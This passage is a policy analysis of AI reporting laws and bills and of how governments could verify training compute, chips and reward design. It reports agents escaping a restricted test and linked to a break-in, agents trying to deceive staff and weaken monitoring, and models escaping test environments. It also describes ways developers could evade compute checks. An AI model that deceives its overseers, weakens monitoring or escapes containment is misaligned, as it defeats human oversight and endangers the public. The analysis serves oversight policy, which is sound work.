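Federal policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 invites companies to submit certain advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that it commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The companies had until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December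 2026).

The accord could improve companies' own supervision, but it covers only six companies. Audits also happen on the auditor's schedule, so they may not give the government notice of a particular training run.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Models over 10²⁶ operations; clusters over 10²⁰ per second | Current and planned training, weights, security, test results; cluster size and location | Ongoing | Commerce Department | Those of the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
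| Commerce's 2024 proposed rule | Same levels of compute | Activities now and in the next six months; answers to questions | Every quarter; 30 days for answers | Commerce Department | As above | Never final |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notice that a model qualifies; serious incidents; documentation on request | Two weeks; incidents without undue delay | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
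| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, risks from internal use | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries usually every three months | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incidents | Incidents: 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
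| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced models that the order covers | Access for cybersecurity testing | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | None | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Signature by six companies | Internal controls, oversight teams, outside audits | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 | Independent committee | None | Voluntary |

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would create a national reporting system under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

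The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (The July text prints this as "10✖26", which is 260.) The total includes any fine-tuning, RL or other substantial modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. If a company starts with a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of RL, the result crosses the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

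Under this wording, a hobbyist who spends a hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model already above the 10²⁶ threshold has arguably trained a model above it too, and would owe the same basic reports as a large laboratory. The bill directs the Under Secretary to define which modifications are substantial, and requiring a minimum amount of further compute or spending would exempt the hobbyist.

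The duties grow with the developer's size, and each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | A public report by the time it releases each new model; reports of serious incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | A public safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and a summary of risks from internal use, usually every three months |
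| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to register before it could develop, deploy or operate a covered model. The registration would have to contain only the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. It wouldn't give the early notice that the 2024 proposal needs, because it needn't mention any model, chip or training plan. If a company has spent a billion dollars on AI, a regulator usually already knows that it exists and who owns it. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

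The regulator would learn more from the quarterly summaries. These cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, so they could describe an agent that the company has not released. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes storing a model, but the required summary covers only internal use, so it could still omit a base model that Company A has stored but not yet used.

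The bill is stronger on incidents. A developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Incidents include theft of weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, by contrast, theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

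That difference could have mattered in the Hugging Face case, in which nobody was hurt. If "loss of control" includes agents getting out of a restricted test, OpenAI's 72 hours to report might have started in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. The government would then have had a report more than six weeks before the company discovered the break-in. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't lost control because a team could still switch the agents off. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add wording on containment because of this incident.

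A later incident fits the deception category better. In *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's disclosure that agents doing internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this behaviour only if it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

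The bill would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of more efficient algorithms, but the Under Secretary could only raise them or leave them alone. In the earlier illustration of improving algorithms, a dangerous model would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of a review after two years, about a ninth of the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "change" in the bill.

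Unlike most reporting rules, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover versions of the model that its developer or associates had fine-tuned. Each day of violation could carry a $10 million penalty, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

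This answers much of the objection that reports are useless without the power to act on them. The difficulty is the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". That would cover an agent already breaking into power stations, but it might not cover a base model that needs another $21 million of training, which is the stage at which a government that accepted the case for the 2024 proposal would want to intervene.

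The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That would displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but if the federal threshold became outdated, no state could set a lower one.

### The Secure AI Act

According to King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has no fixed compute threshold and covers any model, or combination of models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests and revise them over time.

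The bill is closer than the FRONTIER Act to the idea of a covered resource because it includes the words "could be modified." It would cover a base model because of what someone could make from it, including small models that are cheap to convert, which a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses.

The phrase sets no limit on how much modification counts, however. With enough money, a company could modify almost any language model until it performed well at something dangerous, but most of that ability would then come from the company's spending rather than from the original model. The word "easily" in the 2023 order at least suggested a limit. A statute could set an explicit one by covering only models that someone could convert for less than a given sum, such as the $50 million used earlier.

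A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The NSA could then examine the model itself rather than rely on a description of it. Those 21 days are longer than the 12 days between Moonshot's announcement of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and the date by which it had promised to release the weights.

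The bill counts its reporting deadline back from a model's release, though, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, such as the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A company could build an LTPA and run it internally for a year without having to report anything to the NSA.

The NSA also couldn't block a release. It would share guidance on security threats, which the company could ignore. King & Spalding add that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days. A company that refused access would get a notice and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without that guidance. A company with billions in revenue might be willing to pay that minimum, $36.5 million a year, for secrecy. The bill would also create a public registry at NIST, which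 would at least list advanced models, whereas the FRONTIER Act's registry would list companies.

### Other bills, and the prospects in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require more than reporting. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply code, training data or weights on request, and could not release a covered model until they complied. A much weaker House bill from 2024, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST to look into a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents.

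Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, registered outside evaluators would assess advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a model, and could do so only if there was an imminent danger that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider its risk thresholds and revise the part that overrides state laws.

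These bills all faced obstacles in the Congress elected in 2024. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of November.

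The Senate was no faster. Bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, including one of Warner's. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that he promised to keep pushing for it.

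The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form any legislation would take, and thought states might move faster.

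### Which rules would arrive in time

Applying the rules to the same three holders shows the differences most clearly: Company A with its unreleased base model, the start-up before its RL run, and a company with 100,000 idle chips.

| Rule | Company A's base model (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | The start-up's plan (5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total) | 100,000 idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Reported before training | Not covered | Reported |
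| EU AI Act | Reported around the start of training, if the company will offer the model in the EU | Reported, by a narrow margin | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Covered, but with no report specifically about the planned conversion | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | If the company is large, it registers itself but not the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Secure AI Act (proposed) | Access 21 days before release, if at all | Perhaps, 21 days before release | Not covered |

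The EU has the only rules in force under which a government would reliably learn about a particular model before anyone could turn it into a dangerous agent. No rule in force requires the company that owns the idle chips to report them, although it could use them to build such an agent from scratch in five to six weeks. The United States had a rule covering both models and chips in 2023 but later dropped it.

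None of these laws and bills expressly requires a developer to state how far ahead its system plans. EU law comes closest, because it requires technical documentation to describe what a model is designed to optimise for and lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether to apply the stricter rules. But a company could truthfully write that its model maximises a shop's profit without saying whether it counts profit over a day or a year.

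Asking developers for the longest time between an action and a reward that depends on it would fix this. The Commission could include that question in a request for information now. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could probably add it to the required contents of safety frameworks and incident reports, but not to the registry, because the bill itself sets the registry's contents. The start-up would not have to answer in any case, because its compute is about half the threshold.

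## How a government could check the reports

The start-up in the earlier example told the government that it would train its agent on 4,000 rented chips for six weeks and reward it for six months of simulated profit. An official can check the number of chips fairly easily, since 4,000 of them fill a large room and use a lot of electricity. The reward is harder to check because it is a few lines of code, which the company could change in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing.

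### What shows from outside

A government can start by asking the companies that make AI chips where the chips went. There are only a few such companies to ask, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Officials can also detect a large site by its electricity use. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes. The power company knows about a customer of that size, and the cooling equipment shows up in satellite photographs.

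Weights are much harder to see. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind Faraday, fits on a memory stick. Training code takes up far less space. Copying these files leaves the originals in place, so an inventory won't reveal a second copy. An official can learn about the files only by getting access to the company's computers or from someone who already has access.

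Even computing is only visible in bulk. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but a training run uses just 40% of that because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ten thousand chips then do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 289 days. The table compares this with smaller runs. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is what its reported $294,000 would have bought at 2024 rental prices, and the one for Faraday leaves out its experiments.

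| Training run | With 10,000 chips | With 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Under 3 days | 289 days |
| DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, about 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Faraday's reinforcement learning, about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

A developer can hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP among other jobs at a big data centre, where it would take three days, or spread it over most of a year on a hundred Nvidia H100 chips in a back room. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hundred would cost around $3 million. They would fit in 13 servers and use about as much electricity as a supermarket.

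Neither trick works for the 10²⁶ FLOP run that produces a powerful base model. The last step towards a dangerous long-term planning agent (LTPA) may be too small to detect, but training the base model is usually the largest computing job the company has ever run. This is a strong practical reason to require reports on base models. A government that knows which companies have one can watch those companies for even small training runs. It loses this advantage once somebody publishes the weights, because it no longer has a short list of places to check.

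### The available checks

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded dozens of possible checks by how ready the technology was. The grades run from low, where there is no working prototype, to high, where no technical hurdle remains. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard verification is. The table combines their grades with later developments.

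| Check | What it can establish | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud companies | Who paid for how much computing | Technically simple, but none of the laws compared earlier requires them |
| Tracking of chip sales | Who is supposed to have each chip | High readiness; in use for some exports, while a full registry is only a proposal |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Low readiness in 2025; Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check on exported chips |
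| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are there, and what the company's records contain | High readiness |
| Monitoring built into chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Low readiness; still research |
| Whistleblowers | What a project is really for | High readiness; California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious risks |

#### Cloud companies and registries

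A cloud company's record of chip-hours can show that a customer has understated its compute. But the record doesn't show what the model learned to do, and a company that owns its chips has no cloud company to report on it. The closest American attempt to make cloud companies report on their customers was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have covered only foreign customers.

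A registry would fill some of the gap by recording the owner and address of every advanced chip. Sellers would report each sale, and owners would report when they moved, resold or scrapped a chip. Chips bought before the registry began would be harder to track. New chips will soon outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 100,000 old chips are enough to build a dangerous agent, they will still be enough after the world has made ten million new ones.

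#### Chips that give away their location

A government could check that a chip is where the registry says it should be by having a trusted server send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the server is in Singapore and the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, couldn't answer in less than 17 milliseconds.

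A slow response proves little, because a busy network also causes delays, and a chip with no internet connection doesn't respond. The method works only if the rules treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. It also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to respond from another machine in the expected location.

The industry disagrees about whether chipmakers can do this. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing,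 and Nvidia did not comment. The private view is more believable, since Nvidia had little to gain by exaggerating how easily it could comply with a rule it might not want.

On 9 December 2026, The Business Times reported that the House had included the bill and two other export-control bills in the final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

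The Chip Security Act may not require location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location signal or a periodic audit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits on a predictable schedule give a company time to move its chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound whatever the final wording, because a few people with a van could move 13 servers overnight.

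The committee's version also covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It would help catch smugglers, but the American government couldn't use it to learn anything about a data centre in Texas.

### Finding out what the chips were doing

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry, and read the training code. Reading the code should expose the company from the earlier example that reported a translation system but rewarded its model for simulated profit. But the company might show the inspector a different program from the one it ran.

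The government could require companies to keep training records that they can't rewrite later. During training, the company would save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals, together with the data and rewards it used in between. It would immediately send the government a short digital fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. An inspector could then repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and check whether each result matches the next saved snapshot. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the company has faked 50 of them, repeating 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one fake and takes 6% of the original computation. Small rounding differences between chips make the comparison harder. Barnett and colleagues gave monitoring by software a low grade for readiness and noted that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

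Such records help only with runs that the company admits to. To look for undisclosed runs, an inspector would have to account for all the computing on the site. In three months, 10,000 chips at 40% use perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company's records account for 98% of that, the missing 2% looks like an ordinary bookkeeping error but would be enough for about 400 training runs the size of Faraday's.

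#### Training or inference

Much of a data centre's computing is inference, which means running finished models for customers. If an inspector could recognise inference from outside, most of the work on the site would need no further check. The first broad round of training uses thousands of chips that work in step and constantly exchange results, whereas customers' requests arrive at random and a small group of chips can answer each one alone. Training of this kind and inference therefore leave different patterns in a site's network traffic and power use.

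Reinforcement learning (RL) blurs the difference between training and inference, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which is inference. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. If a developer has the model attempt each task eight times and trains only on the best attempt, generation accounts for 16 of every 22 operations, or 73%. So the method works worst on the stage of training that turns a model into a long-term planner.

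Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will one day make the distinction automatically. Until then, their plan relies on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

#### Insiders and penalties

Whistleblowers are the best check on a false statement of purpose, because an engineer on the project already knows what the reward is, and they need no new technology. They are less likely to expose small projects, which are also harder to detect by their computing. If each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 50 has a 64% chance of being exposed that year and a team of six has an 11% chance.

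A penalty for false reports gives a company a reason to tell the truth even when checks are rare. Suppose that hiding a training run is worth $100 million to a company and that the government has a 5% chance of finding out. The fine has to exceed $2 billion before lying loses the company money on average. If better inspections raise the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $200 million is enough. With a 5% chance of detection, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would cost the company an average of $50,000 for each violation.

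Large fines are dangerous if they also punish honest mistakes, which will be common when a start-up has to estimate the compute used to train a model it downloaded. A law could reserve the heavy penalties for statements that a company knew were false and let companies correct other errors without punishment. It could also require a named executive to sign the report and face prison for knowingly false statements, since shareholders pay a company's fines.

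### Ways around the checks

A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies. If it rents a tenth of the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run from each of ten companies, each company sees only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the law makes cloud companies report only customers who use 10²⁶ FLOP, none of them will report the developer. The threshold for cloud companies therefore has to be well below the threshold for developers, and a single agency has to add up each customer's figures across companies.

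The first round of training is awkward to divide among distant sites because their chips have to share results so often. Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to divide because each attempt at a task is independent. Ten sites can generate attempts and send them to an eleventh, which updates the weights and periodically sends back a new copy. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, sending a copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 minutes.

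The agency also has to know who the customer is to get its sums right. The developer could rent each tenth through a different front company, and events in 2026 suggest that people already use front companies to get chips.

#### Smuggled chips

On 8 December 2026, the US Justice Department charged a Chinese executive with helping the Singapore company Megaspeed smuggle advanced Nvidia chips to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. According to the indictment, the executive paid for servers, helped arrange their shipment, and used companies he controlled to hide who had really ordered them.

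These are allegations. One defendant in the wider case is awaiting trial, two are fugitives, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. If prosecutors are right, the chips were in the wrong country while the sales records looked normal.

Smuggling could supply enough chips for a large training run. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, describes an alleged scheme worth billions of dollars. At 2025 prices, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100 chips, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 45 days.

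The government may not have lacked information. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) describes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce began to examine Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns. The December charges came two years later. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) gave one explanation, saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

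If the insiders are right, better tracking would not have solved the problem, because the office that received the warnings didn't follow them up. The 2023 executive order sent developers' reports to the same department, and the FRONTIER Act would too. A legislature could reduce the risk of warnings being ignored by requiring that a second agency get a copy of each report, or that an inspector general count how many warnings led to an investigation.

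The case also shows how investigators work without a registry. The Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia, according to sources cited in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). A subpoena demands evidence and is not an accusation, and the department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive broke the law. Officials have to suspect something before they can send a subpoena, but a registry would let them look for suspicious patterns in everyone's purchases.

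#### Development abroad

A company might also train its agent in a country that doesn't require reports. The home government can still regulate a company that has staff, assets or customers at home, for instance by making it report what its foreign subsidiaries do. It has no such power over a foreign laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

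Those figures weaken the case for a ban more than the case for a reporting duty, because a domestic ban may only change who builds the first long-term planning agent. A government that collects reports still learns what its own companies could build, and can use that to roughly estimate what foreign companies will be able to build a few months later.

### A draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues propose halting all work on stronger general-purpose AI, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in American laws, and some models that anyone can download already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train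 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with as much compute.

This ban is much wider than the one Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024, which makes compliance easier to verify. An inspector who finds a run of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't need to know what it is for. Under the 2024 proposal, the same run would be legal for a translation system but illegal for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, so the inspector would have to examine the rewards. The wider ban also has a much greater downside, because it prohibits the translation system too.

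The coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary scheme because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also think remote checks can't replace finding the chips, since an owner could decline to install the software update that makes a chip report on itself.

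No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40% use, 16 such chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where training starts to require approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where it is banned. A small group could therefore evade the approval rule without much trouble but could hardly break the ban.

The margin would shrink quickly if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the largest safe cluster would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two. A single invention can have a similar effect at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore also prohibit some research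 and limit approved training runs to methods on an agreed list. They expect this to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

The ban on research is the hardest part of the plan to verify. Interviews, informants and intelligence work can reveal a large secret project, but they could miss a few people testing a better training method on a small scale with ordinary computers. RL causes a similar problem, because a run like Faraday's, taken by itself, is below even the 10²² limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a major advance in the use of fine-tuning or inference would threaten the agreement.

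A government might also break the agreement openly. The plan leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current models. A country with 100,000 of them could expel the inspectors and finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days. Destroying the chips and the factories would extend the warning time to perhaps a decade, but Scher and colleagues judged that too great a sacrifice. They rely instead on sanctions and, if those fail, on stronger measures to disrupt the project.

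They wrote that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that delay could undermine it. Anthropic has progressed faster since then, and METR doesn't attribute this to more computing, so a limit based on computing is less secure now.

### Where the talks stand

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this soon. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness, and governments have taken some first steps.

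Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. Days later, both governments announced further talks by November and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

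An incident channel between the United States and China would be useful if an agent escaped from a data centre in one country and spread to the other. But it carries only what each government chooses to send, usually after something has gone wrong, so neither could use it to find out whether the other was training a dangerous agent. The American export controls now before Congress would make checking harder. They aim to keep advanced chips out of China, which gives China a reason to hide the chips it has.

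On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

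The compact is still only a proposal, but two of its aims concern reporting and independent checks, and both the United States and China belong to the G20. Under the compact as described so far, developers would report risks and incidents but would have no explicit duty to declare chips or base models. The institute could add such a duty to its standards by asking each government to collect reports on large training runs before they start, and to tell the other governments how many it had received.

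## What the rule would cost: innovation, openness, secrecy and concentrated power

Reporting would cost far less than the ban it is meant to support, so a legislature should weigh the two separately. A measure that costs C a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a loss of L by more than C/L.

Suppose the loss is $1 trillion. A reporting regime that costs $50 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the loss by

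$50 million / $1 trillion = 1/20,000,

for instance from 2% to 1.995%. A ban that makes the economy forgo $100 billion a year has to cut the chance by 1 in 10, for instance from 15% to 5%. On these figures, anyone who puts the yearly chance below 10% should reject the ban, even if it would work perfectly.

A trillion dollars may be far too low. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to roughly 77,000 deaths. An agent that permanently escaped human control could do much more harm than that.

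| Size of the loss | Cut in yearly chance that justifies reporting | Cut in yearly chance that justifies the ban |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers saw a more than 10% chance that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 10% chance is about 0.5% a year. At that rate, reporting would break even if it removed a hundredth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. A ban that removed half the risk would break even only if the loss were at least $40 trillion, which is about a third of annual world economic output, or about 3 million deaths at $13 million per death. Reporting can therefore pay for itself by preventing much smaller disasters than the ban, which would have to prevent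 one on the scale of a major pandemic.

### What the sum leaves out

Nobody could observe a cut of 1 in 20,000, so the calculation shows how little reporting has to achieve but not whether it would achieve it. Reports also prevent nothing unless somebody acts on them, and acting costs money. Suppose officials wrongly suspend one training run a year and the delay costs its developer $450 million. The regime would then cost $500 million a year and would have to cut the chance of the loss by 1 in 2,000 to break even.

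The $100 billion figure for the ban's cost could easily be too low. If long-term planning agents (LTPAs) would have brought forward by one year a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, the delay alone would cost $130 billion at the Department of Transportation's value per life. However, a society can later lift a ban on these agents, but it can't reverse a permanent loss of control. Bengio and colleagues argue that this calls for the precautionary principle, under which people evaluate a severe risk carefully before taking it, even if they don't know how likely it is.

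Critics could add that reporting rules usually lead to stricter ones. SB 53, California's reporting law, took effect in January 2026. By November, the governor was recommending state safety standards for all AI developers, compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, was one of the advisers. But *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) attributes the change to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments. Stricter rules are reasonable if reports reveal a problem. A legislator who votes for reporting should still expect to have to consider more burdensome rules soon afterwards.

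### What compliance costs

The best official estimate of the time reporting would take comes from the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies (Federal Register, 2024). It expected these companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reports. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time.

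CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, telecoms and internet companies, replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no figure of its own. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports one outside estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, from Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. For 333 hours of work, Wan's figures work out to at least $1,700 an hour, so Wan was presumably counting much more work.

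Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. They gave 280, 380 and 1,140. This is weak evidence, since chatbots have no experience filing such reports, but official estimates aren't much better. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

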